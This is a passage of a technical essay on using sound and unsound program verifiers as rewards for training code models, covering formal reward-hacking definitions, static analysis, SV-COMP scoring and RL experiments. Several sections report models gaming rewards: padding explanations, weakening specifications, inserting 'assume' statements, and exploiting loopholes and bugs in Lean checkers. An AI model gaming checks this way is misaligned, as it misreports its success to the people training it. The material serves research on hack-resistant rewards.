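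A sound verifier also limits how far the success rate can fall when the reward rises. Let r be a policy's reward before training and m its probability of a false rejection, so its success rate is r + m. If training raises the reward to r′, the new success rate is at least r′, which is more than r, so the success rate has fallen by less than m. For example, if the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of what the initial policy writes, raising the reward cannot lower the success rate by more than one percentage point.

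A complete but unsound verifier offers no such protection. A policy could start with 90% correct programs and a reward of 0.9, and end with no correct programs and a reward of 1. Under the formal definition, this is a hack, but so is a drop of a thousandth of a percentage point in the share of correct programs under a sound verifier.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". They worry less about complex behaviour with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, because training is unlikely to find it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. Simple behaviour with the same mismatch is more worrying, because a policy may start with it and lose it during training. For example, a model trained on ordinary code can already write correct programs without proof annotations, and a program verifier may reject many of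 them. So the "before" policy in the table is extreme, but milder versions of it are realistic.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a good definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for the true reward, with only results below it counting as hacking. This would exclude trivial losses. But if the threshold were the initial policy's success rate, the switch in the table would still count as hacking.

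### Hackable rewards in training

A reward is hackable if a bad switch exists, whether or not training would make it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair is hackable doesn't tell us whether the trained policy will do well or badly. Skalse and colleagues agree that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". In the table, for example, every program from the "before" policy earns 0, so Group Relative Policy Optimization would have nothing to learn from.

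Moya and colleagues apply the definition to pairs of policies from the same training run. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the success rate is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 80% to 84% while q rises from 25% to 30%. Success then falls from 60% to 58.8%, because the share of accepted answers that are correct falls proportionally more than acceptance rises. In their idealised model of training, a run contains a hack exactly when this happens at some point.

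A simple simulation varied only the initial value of q. When q started at 10%, correctness and reward both improved. At 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. The reward was formally hackable in all three cases.

They also produced a severe hack in a small language model. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The verifier accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% were correct.

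*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares imperfect rewards on a different task, in which a model explains why a program allowed or blocked a request. One reward checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to determine the decision and did not penalize extra reasons. The model learned to pad its explanations, and its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another reward couldn't distinguish between some related reasons. Training with it raised the true reward to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs with the exact reward. The paper calls this kind of error harmless, which slightly understates its effect given the 0.905, but the model did improve in both runs. Both imperfect rewards are formally hackable if we allow all stochastic policies, because neither always ranks the better explanation higher.

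### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it. The result depends on each policy's visit counts, which measure how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. When a policy writes just one program, its visit counts are the probabilities of it writing each possible program. In the corrected version, if the visit counts of a finite set of policies don't all lie on one line, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

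The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. But if there are just two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, a non-trivial proxy must either rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or reverse them, which makes it hackable. The same problem arises for any set of policies on a single line, such as different mixtures of the same two programs. The correction excludes these cases.

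Rice's theorem does not rule out an unhackable computable reward when there are finitely many policies and each mixes finitely many programs. But the corrected result shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The proof starts with the true reward and changes it gradually, stopping as soon as two policies that had different expected rewards have the same one. To do this in practice, we would need to know the policies' true success rates, and then we could just choose the best policy.

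The exception is even less useful during training, because each update creates a new policy that depends on the reward. A proxy that correctly ranks the saved versions of a model from one run may fail on those from the next. A model with a fixed number of 16-bit weights technically has only finitely many possible policies, but there are so many that the first tie in the proof could come after a tiny change to the true reward, leaving a proxy almost identical to it.

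Policies that always write the same program are a more useful special case. For these policies, a hack is a switch from a correct program to a wrong one with a higher reward. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, it must reject the correct program and accept the wrong one for this to happen. So any verifier that is sound or complete is formally unhackable over these policies. This result holds for all programs, and it doesn't conflict with the derivation because it excludes policies that mix programs.

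This helps when choosing between finished programs, since neither kind of verifier ever scores a wrong program above a correct one, though a complete verifier may score them equally. It doesn't help much with reinforcement learning, which depends on comparing the rewards of different programs written by the policy.

### Three meanings of "unhackable"

People can mean at least three things when they call a code reward unhackable:

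| Meaning | Can an algorithm achieve it for all programs? |
|---|---|
| It never pays for a wrong program | Yes, with any sound verifier |
| It pays for exactly the correct programs | No, by Rice's theorem, though it is possible for some restricted languages |
| No change of policy raises it while lowering the success rate | Only with a constant reward if we allow all mixtures, but with any sound or complete verifier if each policy writes a single program |

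Audits of real tests usually check whether the tests reward wrong programs. Rajan, for instance, calls a task hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the project's own fix. Another team had trained a model on 873 coding attempts that passed their tests, and a language model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes.

A formally unhackable reward needn't meet this standard. A constant reward of 1 is formally unhackable even though it rewards every wrong program. A reward of 0.8 for correct programs and 0.3 for wrong ones would also be formally unhackable, if we could compute it. A proof checker without bugs never rewards a wrong program, but it is formally hackable because it rejects some correct ones. For a designer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding wrong programs, soundness is a better goal than formal unhackability.

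## How does static analysis work under the same limit?

Static analysers examine a program's text without running it, usually to check whether the program can fail in a particular way, such as dividing by zero. If we count a crash as output, "never divides by zero" is a semantic property, so no algorithm can decide it for all programs. Engineers have still used static analysers for decades, including on flight control software.

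### What analysers give up

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that handles every program, always gives a definite answer and is always right. Every static analyser lacks at least one of these properties. It may answer "unknown", raise false alarms (warnings about errors that can't happen) or miss some errors. Or it may handle only programs written in a restricted language or programs that someone has annotated.

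A false alarm is often an "unknown" result. A tool that tries to prove programs safe may raise an alarm on a line only because it found no proof that the line is safe.

Cuoq (2013), in *Of compiler warnings discussions*, describes a tool that warns about every use of a pointer or array in a C program. Like a verifier that rejects everything, it misses no errors but is useless. A useful tool also has to keep false alarms rare, though only on the programs that people want to analyse. Cuoq, who worked on the analyser Frama-C, reports mixed results from using it on three real programs. On the compression library QuickLZ, Frama-C raised a few false alarms and found a bug. On the reference code for the hash function Skein, it raised no false alarms and found no bugs. On the compression library Zlib, it raised plenty of false alarms and found one very minor problem.

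Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, describe the choice as a trade-off among missed errors, computing time, and the time users spend on the tool, including on spurious warnings. They expect tools that miss nothing to succeed where this takes little extra time or where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. They also expect most such tools to need annotations, because a little extra information can turn an undecidable problem into one solvable in time proportional to the program's length.

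Type checkers are the most familiar example. They make sure that a program never uses, say, a piece of text where it needs a number. Programmers usually declare the type of each variable, so the checker can go through the program line by line. But it also rejects some programs that would run correctly. Java's checker rejects a program that stores a number in a text variable, even if that line can never run. The programmer deletes or rewrites the line, and hardly anyone considers this a serious limit on what they can write in Java.

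Xie and colleagues note that C and C++, the most widely used languages of the 1980s, had deliberately unsound type systems because a sound one seemed too slow and awkward. Java, in the mid-1990s, was the first widely used language whose designers intended its type system to be sound.

### Two uses of the word "sound"

As Xie and colleagues explain, a logical system is sound if it proves only valid arguments. A bug detection tool is sound if it detects every error of a certain kind. These definitions agree if we treat the absence of warnings as a proof that the program has no such errors. For example, if a tool that reports every possible division by zero reports none in a program, then the program never divides by zero. The tool is therefore a sound verifier in the sense used so far, with "never divides by zero" as the specification.

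The word "sound" can cause confusion when people treat the bug report as the tool's conclusion. They then use it to mean that every reported bug is real, which this report calls completeness. A tool with this property may still miss most bugs, so it would be a poor guard against false acceptances.

### An interval analysis

Consider this short program:

```
x = a whole number from 1 to 10, chosen by the user
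y = x - x + 1
z = 100 / y
```

Since x − x is always 0, y is always 1 and the division is safe. A simple analyser checks this by keeping an interval for each variable, which is a lowest and a highest possible value. It calculates with the intervals according to fixed rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

The rule for subtraction gets the lowest result by subtracting the largest value from the smallest. The analyser then proceeds as follows:

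1. x is in [1, 10].
2. x − x is in [1 − 10, 10 − 1] = [−9, 9].
3. y = x − x + 1 is in [−9 + 1, 9 + 1] = [−8, 10].
4. The interval for y contains 0, so the analyser warns that the third line may divide by zero.

This is a false alarm. It arises in step 2 because the interval [1, 10] doesn't record that both copies of x have the same value, so the rule has to allow for the first x being 1 while the second is 10.

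If the programmer replaces the second line with `y = 1`, the interval for y is [1, 1], which doesn't contain 0, so the warning disappears. The analyser's verdict changes because the program's text has changed, even though the program computes the same function as before.

This method is called abstract interpretation, and Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977. The analyser runs the program on descriptions of values, such as intervals, instead of on actual values. Each operation in the language needs a matching operation on descriptions, whose result must cover everything the real operation could produce. If every matching operation meets this condition, the interval at each line contains every value the variable can have there. If the divisor's interval excludes 0, this proves that the division is safe, but an interval that includes 0 doesn't show whether the division can fail.

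Where two branches of a program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that covers both. If y is −1 on one branch and 1 on the other, the combined interval is [−1, 1], which contains 0, so the analyser raises another false alarm.

Loops need more care, because the analyser has to halt even if the program doesn't. Suppose a loop starts with i = 0 and adds 1 on each pass. The interval for i grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, and following every pass could take forever. When the upper end keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with infinity, giving [0, ∞), which covers every pass. This step, called widening, loses precision but lets the analyser finish in finite time. If the loop runs only while i is less than 100, the analyser can then use that condition to tighten the interval to [0, 100].

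More detailed descriptions remove some false alarms. For example, an analyser that also records differences between variables can determine that x − x is 0. The extra detail takes more computing time, and other programs will still cause false alarms.

An analyser also has to allow for every possible input. In an example of Cuoq's, a C program reads a character and uses its code as an index into an array of five items. The code can be anything from −1, which marks the end of the input, to 255. Frama-C warns that the index may lie anywhere in that range, but the valid range is 0 to 4. This alarm is correct unless something outside the program restricts the input. If the user knows of such a restriction but doesn't specify it in the analysis, the alarm will look false.

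### Proving that flight software doesn't crash

Astrée is an analyser based on abstract interpretation that looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as division by zero or access outside an array. According to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the tool's home page at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The analysis of the 132,000-line program was fully automatic and took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. From January 2004, the developers extended the tool to handle the flight control software of the A380.

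*The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) reports a proof for large control software with no false alarms. Having none matters because even one alarm leaves the proof incomplete until someone investigates it by hand, which is slow and error-prone.

The developers got to zero false alarms by restricting the programs. Astrée specialises in control software that runs in a fixed cycle, much of it generated automatically from a more abstract design. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas, who worked at Airbus, say that it is far more precise on such programs than general-purpose analysers. It still produced a few false alarms at first, and for safety and industrial reasons they had to eliminate these by tuning the analysis.

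Larger and less regular programs are harder to analyse. Airbus's primary flight control software had 130,000 lines for the first version of the A340, 250,000 for the second and a million for the A380 (Cousot, 2007). A later tool, AstréeA, handles programs in which several tasks run at once. According to ANR, the French research funding agency, AstréeA could analyse the whole of a 1.6-million-line Airbus program after four years of work, but with many alarms. Miné and Delmas, however, say that it reports all run-time errors in software of this type with few false positives. Neither source disputes that the tool is sound, but they differ on how many safe lines it fails to prove safe.

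### Proving that programs halt

A tool that is allowed to answer "unknown" can prove that a great many programs halt. People often misread the halting problem, as they do Rice's theorem, and conclude that a tool can never prove that a program halts.

The usual method is to find a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and can't fall forever. Take this loop, where x and y are whole numbers:

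```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if the user enters 1:
        x = x - 1
        y = y + 1
    else:
        y = y - 1
```

Neither variable falls on every pass, but 2x + y always falls by 1. If the user enters 1, for example, it changes by −2 + 1 = −1. Since 2x + y is positive whenever the loop continues, a loop that starts with x = 3 and y = 4 makes at most 10 passes, whatever the user enters. Finding this formula is hard, although checking it is easy.

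Suppose we replace `y = y + 1` with a line that lets the user set y to any number. No formula of this kind works now, because y can jump to any size. The loop still halts, because x falls each time the user sets y, and x can fall only so many times. Newer tools handle such cases by looking for several quantities instead of one. In this loop, over any stretch of consecutive passes, either x or y ends lower than it started. The tool must check every such stretch, not just single passes, because a loop could lower x and raise y on one pass, do the reverse on the next, and go on forever.

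By 2011, tools of this kind could prove that moderately large programs halt, including Windows device drivers, though they didn't scale much beyond 30,000 lines. They have improved since. In SV-COMP 2026, an annual competition for program verifiers, the best tool in the termination category solved 1,780 of 2,146 tasks, or 83% (Beyer and Strejček, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, 2026). It wrongly reported that one program runs forever, but never wrongly reported that a program halts.

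### Running code from strangers

Astrée's users want their own programs to pass, but a code reward is more like a computer that receives a program from an untrusted source.

In 1997, George Necula proposed a solution to that problem called proof-carrying code. The receiver publishes safety rules, such as which parts of memory a program may use. The program's author sends it with a formal proof that it follows the rules. The receiver checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the author does most of the work.

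The receiver has to trust the checker and the safety rules, but not the program's author or the network. If someone alters the program on the way and the proof is no longer valid for it, the receiver rejects the program. If the proof is still valid, the altered program is safe too.

A system called eBPF lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program there could crash the machine or take it over, so a verifier checks each one first, without requiring a proof from the user. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks a range of possible values for each variable, much like an interval analysis. It rejects any program it can't show to be safe.

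Some of the rejected programs are safe. For instance, the verifier stops after examining a million instructions and rejects the program whether or not anything is wrong with it. Programmers who write for eBPF learn to avoid such rejections by adding a check that a position lies within an array, even if they already know that it does, or by rewriting a loop so that the verifier can determine where it ends.

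The eBPF verifier has also accepted unsafe programs because of bugs in its code. In several cases, the verifier's rule for an operation was wrong, so the range it calculated for a variable didn't contain the variable's actual value. An attacker could write a program that passed the check and accessed memory it should not have. Partly for this reason, many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default.

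Like the bugs in Lean's kernel, these failures don't come from undecidability. A correct rule existed for each operation, and developers fixed the bugs once they knew about them.

### How a competition scores "unknown"

SV-COMP gives each tool a program and a property, such as "never accesses invalid memory". The tool has 15 minutes of processor time to answer "true" (the program has the property) or "false" (it doesn't). Beyer and Strejček give the scores:

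| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "true" | +2 |
| Correct "false" | +1 |
| "Unknown", a timeout or a crash | 0 |
| Wrong "false" (a false alarm) | −16 |
| Wrong "true" (a wrong proof) | −32 |

A wrong proof loses as many points as 16 correct proofs gain. Suppose a tool's analysis gives a 90% chance that a program has the property. Answering "true" would score 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 32 = −1.4 points on average, so "unknown" is better. Guessing "true" raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 16/17, or about 94%, and the threshold for guessing "false" is the same.

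For many tasks, a correct "true" must also come with a witness, a set of facts about the program that helps another tool repeat the proof. If no other tool confirms the witness, the answer earns nothing. In 2026 the organisers cut the time for confirming such a witness from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage proofs that are much easier to check than to find.

The 2026 competition had 36,402 tasks in C. The results page of SV-COMP (2026) classes 24,567 of them as true and 11,835 as false. These were the overall winners:

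| Tool | Score (maximum 60,609) | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 31,472 | 16,550 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 27,979 | 21,632 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 25,471 | 16,158 | 2 | 3 |

CPAchecker solved the most tasks but came second because the competition gives small categories extra weight. The best tools left between 40% and 56% of the tasks unsolved but were almost never wrong about the rest. About one in 4,000 of UAutomizer's "true" answers was wrong.

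Two other tools, Goblint and Mopsa, gave no wrong proofs. They proved 10,364 and 9,766 programs correct, or about 40% of those that have the property. This might be a better record for a reward than the winner's, since a policy in training could learn to write the few kinds of wrong program that UAutomizer accepts. However, a clean record doesn't prove that either tool is sound.

Infer, a bug finder that no team now supports in the competition, scored −131,447 in a category where the maximum was 23,331. On a group of 6,789 tasks in that category, all with correct programs, it scored −104,028. Each false alarm loses 16 points, so Infer must have raised false alarms on at least 6,502 of those tasks. Rice's theorem does not make such a low score unavoidable, since answering "unknown" every time would have scored 0. Infer was probably unsuited to the property being checked.

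### Tools that are unsound on purpose

Airbus's experience is not typical. In *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), Livshits and nine other program analysis researchers from universities and companies write that they know of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs "that does not purposely make unsound choices".

Their main example is `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. The text may not exist until the program runs, so an analyser usually can't examine it. A sound analyser would have to assume `eval` might do anything, including changing every variable, and could then prove almost nothing about the rest of the program. Most analysers instead assume `eval` does nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance. Tools for Java often do the same with reflection, which lets a program choose what to call by name while it runs. Tools for C often ignore some effects of pointer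 arithmetic.

Livshits and colleagues call a tool "soundy" if it covers all possible behaviour for most of the language but deliberately ignores a few features that experts know about. They don't object to such tools, since many users can tolerate missed errors, for example in code completion. But they want researchers to list the ignored features openly and measure the effect, because the features are common, and very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` altogether.

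The finding concerns only tools that analyse whole programs in mainstream languages. Livshits and colleagues treat type systems separately because these check a program piece by piece. Program verifiers such as Dafny also work piece by piece, with the help of annotations. Livshits and colleagues say that tools could in principle handle all these features soundly, but that the results would usually be too imprecise to be useful. The unsound choices therefore do not follow from undecidability.

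The choice is much riskier in a reward than in a bug finder. Programmers don't normally put their mistakes inside `eval` to hide them from an analyser. But if a policy is rewarded for any program without warnings, and code inside `eval` never causes a warning, training will favour programs that put anything the analyser might flag inside `eval`.

A trainer can avoid this by rejecting every program that uses a feature the analyser ignores. Listing the permitted features is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because a JavaScript program can call `eval` without the word appearing in its text. The resulting verifier is sound again if the analyser handles every permitted feature soundly, but it accepts fewer programs.

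### Finding a fact and checking one

An interval analyser takes a program and must produce a true statement about it, such as "y is between −8 and 10". A verifier is also given the statement, and must either confirm it or answer "don't know". In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare analysis and verification mathematically.

Versions of Rice's theorem hold for both analysers and verifiers. Suppose the statements concern only a program's inputs and outputs, and at least one of them is true of some programs and false of others. Then no sound analyser always returns the strongest true statement, and no sound verifier confirms every true one. There isn't even a best sound analyser, because each one returns a needlessly weak statement about some program, and we can improve it by storing a stronger true statement for that program.

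Any analyser can serve as a verifier that confirms a statement when the analyser's result implies it. For example, if the analyser finds that y is between −8 and 10, the verifier can confirm that y is less than 20, but not that y is nonzero.

We can also turn a verifier into an analyzer if there are only finitely many statements. We give the verifier each statement and return the strongest one it confirms. The verifier must meet a few reasonable conditions. For example, if it confirms two statements, it must also confirm any statement that combines them.

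With infinitely many statements, this can fail. Cousot and colleagues use the statements "the program halts on input 0 within n steps", one for each number n, along with a statement that is true of every program. A verifier can check any of these by running the program for n steps. An analyser with the same power would have to return the true statement with the smallest n, or the statement that is true of every program if the program never halts on input 0. It could then decide whether any given program halts on input 0, which is impossible.

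So verification can be possible where the matching analysis isn't. Cousot and colleagues word their theorem as if this held for every infinite set of statements, but their proof covers only the set in the example. It can't hold for every infinite set, because if every statement in the set is true of all programs, an analyser can return any of them. The proof does establish that no general method turns verifiers into equally powerful analysers.

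A code reward needs only the easier task of checking a program against a specification. The specification comes with the problem, so the verifier doesn't have to work out what the program does. It may still have to search for intermediate facts, such as loop invariants, and that search is a form of analysis. If the policy supplies these facts as proof annotations, the verifier only has to check them.

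### What carries over to rewards

The most useful practice is to treat "unknown" as a failure to pass. A bug finder can't easily do this, because its users need to run their program and will stop using the tool if it raises too many false alarms. But a reward function can return zero when the result is "unknown". This weakens the training signal, since the policy learns nothing from a task if every program it writes triggers a false alarm.

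SV-COMP's scores are a reasonable guide for choosing the verifier, but a trainer should give more weight to wrong proofs and less to unsolved tasks than the competition does, because training can make a rare kind of wrong proof common. Even with a penalty of 32 points for each wrong proof, a tool with three of them won.

A policy can also write code that is easier to check. Airbus wanted to keep its program, so the engineers tuned the analyser until the false alarms were gone. In training, it is often simpler to keep the analyser fixed and let the program change. A policy gets no reward for writing `y = x - x + 1` but does for writing `y = 1`, so training will move it towards `y = 1`. Programmers already adapt their code to Java's type checker and the eBPF verifier in this way. Using Dafny or Verus as a reward applies the same idea to complete specifications.

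Under this pressure, a policy may replace a fast algorithm with a slow one that is easier to prove correct, unless the reward also measures speed.

Most of the tools in this section prove only that a program is free of specific kinds of error, so a trainer who used Astrée alone would give full reward to a program that does nothing. A trainer could combine such a tool with ordinary tests and reward only programs that pass both. The policy would then get no reward for a program that divides by zero, but it could still get reward for one that stores the tests' expected answers.

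## What happens when a sound verifier is used as a training reward?

In two experiments, models trained against program verifiers learned to write many more programs that provably meet their specifications. The verifiers rejected some correct programs, which made training harder, and the models had to be monitored for attempts to change what they had to prove. A proof about a specification also may not apply to the software that someone wants fixed.

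### Self-play with Verus

In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf and colleagues train a model to write Rust programs that pass the program verifier Verus. A solver model writes the programs, and a proposer model keeps writing new specifications for it. The solver starts as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Each round has five steps:

1. The solver writes several programs, with proof annotations, for every specification in a pool.
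2. Verus accepts or rejects each program.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the accepted programs, using at most one per specification. The result is the solver for the next round.
4. They label each specification easy, medium, hard or impossible, according to the share of its programs that Verus accepted.
5. The proposer reads some labelled specifications and writes new ones at a requested difficulty. The valid ones join the pool.

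Even if the proposer writes a pointless specification, Verus accepts only programs that meet it, so wrong solutions don't enter the training data. If a model wrote unit tests instead, wrong programs could pass them and corrupt the training data for every later round.

Wilf and colleagues compare the method with two baselines. AlphaVerus, an earlier system, involves no training and instead puts 50 worked examples in the prompt. Rejection fine-tuning trains the solver in the same way as the full method, but without new specifications. The table gives the chance that a single attempt passes Verus:

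| Test set | AlphaVerus | Rejection fine-tuning | Propose, Solve, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus (274 problems) | 24.1% | 34.5% | 65.6% |
| MBPP (78 problems) | 6.5% | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| HumanEval (85 problems) | 7.2% | 5.6% | 19.1% |

In these runs, both solvers trained on the specifications in the test set, though they never saw human solutions. In a stricter comparison, the solvers trained on Dafny2Verus and were tested on MBPP and HumanEval without training on either. The full method scored 25.3% on MBPP and 16.2% on HumanEval, while rejection fine-tuning scored 11.0% on both. So the benefit of training on the new specifications carried over to benchmarks the solver had not trained on.

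Wilf and colleagues chose to fine-tune only on accepted programs because Verus is sound but not complete. Suppose the solver writes eight programs. Two are correct and accepted, two are correct but lack an annotation that Verus needs, and four are wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimization would give the accepted programs a score of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6, so it would discourage the two correct programs that Verus rejected as strongly as the wrong ones. Fine-tuning on accepted programs leaves out the other six.

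This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The solver never learns from correct programs that Verus rejects, and training makes accepted programs more likely at the expense of all others. Wilf and colleagues did not test whether another reinforcement learning algorithm would do better.

### Rewarding part of a proof

Ma and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. This method's main difficulty with a pass-or-fail reward is that the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, even if one was a single step from a complete proof. Ma and colleagues therefore give credit for the parts of a proof that succeed.

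Proof obligations are the logical statements that a verifier has to prove, and it reports the ones it couldn't. Ma and colleagues sort the obligations into five categories: postconditions (what must hold when the program returns), preconditions (what must hold when it calls another function), safety, loop invariants and termination. For each category c, let N be the number of obligations in the task and e the number of failures. The score for the category is

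r_c = max(0, N − e) / N,

and the obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these scores over the categories that the task contains:

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c.

When the policy has to write a whole program, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. If a task has three postconditions and two safety obligations, and an attempt fails only one postcondition, its score is Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.78. A program that doesn't compile gets 0.

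The obligations are counted before the policy starts. Otherwise, the policy could raise its score by adding obligations that are easy to prove, such as the loop invariant "true".

In a second task, annotation repair, the policy receives a correct program and writes only the proof annotations. The reward here gives invariants the highest weight and includes probes hidden from the policy, which are annotations from a known proof. The environment inserts these probes into the policy's program as extra statements to check, and the policy gets credit when its own annotations are strong enough to prove one.

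The full score adds 2 to Ω if the program verifies and passes an audit for cheating. It subtracts 1 if the policy changed the specification and 3 if the policy told the verifier to assume something it should have proved. This gives the following ranking:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete attempt | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
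| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumed what it should have proved | −2 or less |

Incomplete attempts earn partial credit of at most 1, and complete proofs earn at most 3. A policy could therefore average 1 without completing any proofs, but an average of r means that at least (r − 1)/2 of its attempts are complete proofs, which is at least half for an average of 2.

The policy works on each task for up to 20 turns. It can run the verifier, read the failures, execute the program, revise it and submit it several times, and the best submission counts. The largest policy is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The table gives the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks that it completed after different kinds of training:

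| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on known proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Obligation ratio, audit and bonus | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The pass-or-fail run used the same environment, settings and number of training steps, so the 22.5-point difference on code generation comes from the reward. On annotation repair, the difference is only 1.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning did worse than no training. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn from finished proofs which repair to try when a proof fails.

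The absolute figures for every method are probably a little high, because each comes from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks. But the skill did carry over to HumanEval-Verus, which uses a language and verifier that were both absent from training. The code generation score there rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

Smaller models gained less on code generation, though more on annotation repair. A 14-billion-parameter model rose from 41.8% to 50.0% on DafnyBench code generation, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 13.9% to 27.0%. Without this training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.7% of the code generation tasks in the same environment, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 97.6%.

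Counterexamples can also help a model repair a failed proof. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (2026) presents a 32-billion-parameter model that reads a failed Verus proof, writes a concrete case showing what went wrong, and then repairs the proof. The model's reward also comes from Verus, combined with a separate check that the proof is safe to accept.

### How a policy can cheat a sound verifier

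A sound verifier checks a program only against the specification it receives, so a policy can cheat by changing the specification. In the sorting task, it could delete the "same items" requirement and return an empty list every time. It could instead add a precondition that the input is empty, so the program only has to work for the empty list.

The policy can also leave the specification unchanged and have the verifier accept the conclusion without proof. Dafny, for example, has an `assume` statement, which programmers use while a proof is unfinished. Dafny then treats anything that follows from the assumption as proved.

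Ma and colleagues' audit looks for both kinds of cheating. A specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. A proof check searches for assumptions, axioms, unfinished lemmas and instructions to skip part of the program that the task's author did not put there.

Rice's theorem does not rule out these checks, because they examine a program's text, not the function it computes. No algorithm can decide in general whether a reworded specification means the same as the original, so the audit rejects any change to the specification. This does not disadvantage an honest policy.

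But the list of forbidden constructs has to be complete. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes training a model to write proofs in Lean, with a reward that let the model add its own commands and helper definitions. Around the 80th training step, the pass rate jumped because the model had found loopholes in the check. The researchers repaired the reward and resumed training from that step, which suppressed the fake proofs and led to a model that produced a higher share of valid ones.

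Bugs in the proof tools can have the same effect. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), an earlier 7-billion-parameter prover sometimes exploited a bug in the software around Lean 4.9.0 that let unfinished proofs pass as complete. Lean marks an unfinished step with a special axiom, so an audit can catch these proofs by checking which axioms the theorem depends on. In the paper's own experiments, this audit removed 4 apparent successes when the model had 32 attempts per theorem and 8 when it had 128.

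Lean's developers are also still fixing bugs that directly affect soundness. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three, all of which OpenAI had found by having AI systems attack the software. An agent had used one of them to prove a contradiction in two different ways. Although these bugs were found through deliberate testing rather than in a training run, a policy that came across such a bug during training would be rewarded and could learn to exploit it.

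### A verified program and a failing patch

Even a genuine proof may not be about the code that people run. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) contains formal versions of 500 real repair tasks. One involves a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that cut off part of a histogram because the library calculated the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires the edges to exactly enclose all the points.

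Proving this about the whole of Matplotlib would be impractical, so the proof is about a short separate program that calculates the edges. It assumes as an axiom that one of the library's functions returns every point unchanged in a certain mode. The proof could fail to apply to the real library if the specification differs from what the bug report asks for, if the axiom is false, or if the patch to the library behaves differently from the verified program.

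The benchmark's creators test all three. For example, they run the real functions on many inputs to look for axiom violations and compare the verified program with the repaired library on at least 100,000 inputs. They acknowledge that these tests are not a proof.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma and colleagues measured how much this matters. The policy had to submit a verified Nagini program along with a patch to the real project. Training also rewarded the patch based on the project's own tests, which the policy never saw. On held-out tasks, the share of episodes with a fully verified program rose from 76.1% to 88.1%, and the share whose patch passed the tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. So after training, at least 15.6% of episodes ended with a complete proof but a patch that failed the tests.

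A stronger model makes this mistake less often. When Claude Opus 4.8 was given the correct specification, about 95% of its patches passed the tests. That figure fell by only 0.9 percentage points when the model also had to supply a proof and the proof's program had to agree with the patch. Much of the gap in the training experiment may therefore come from the smaller model's difficulty writing patches, although the two experiments used different sets of tasks.

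### What false rejections cost

A verifier that rejects correct programs gives the policy less to learn from. The reward still favours policies that succeed more often if the verifier rejects every correct program with the same probability, but if it rejects some kinds of correct program more than others, training also favours programs that are easy to prove correct.

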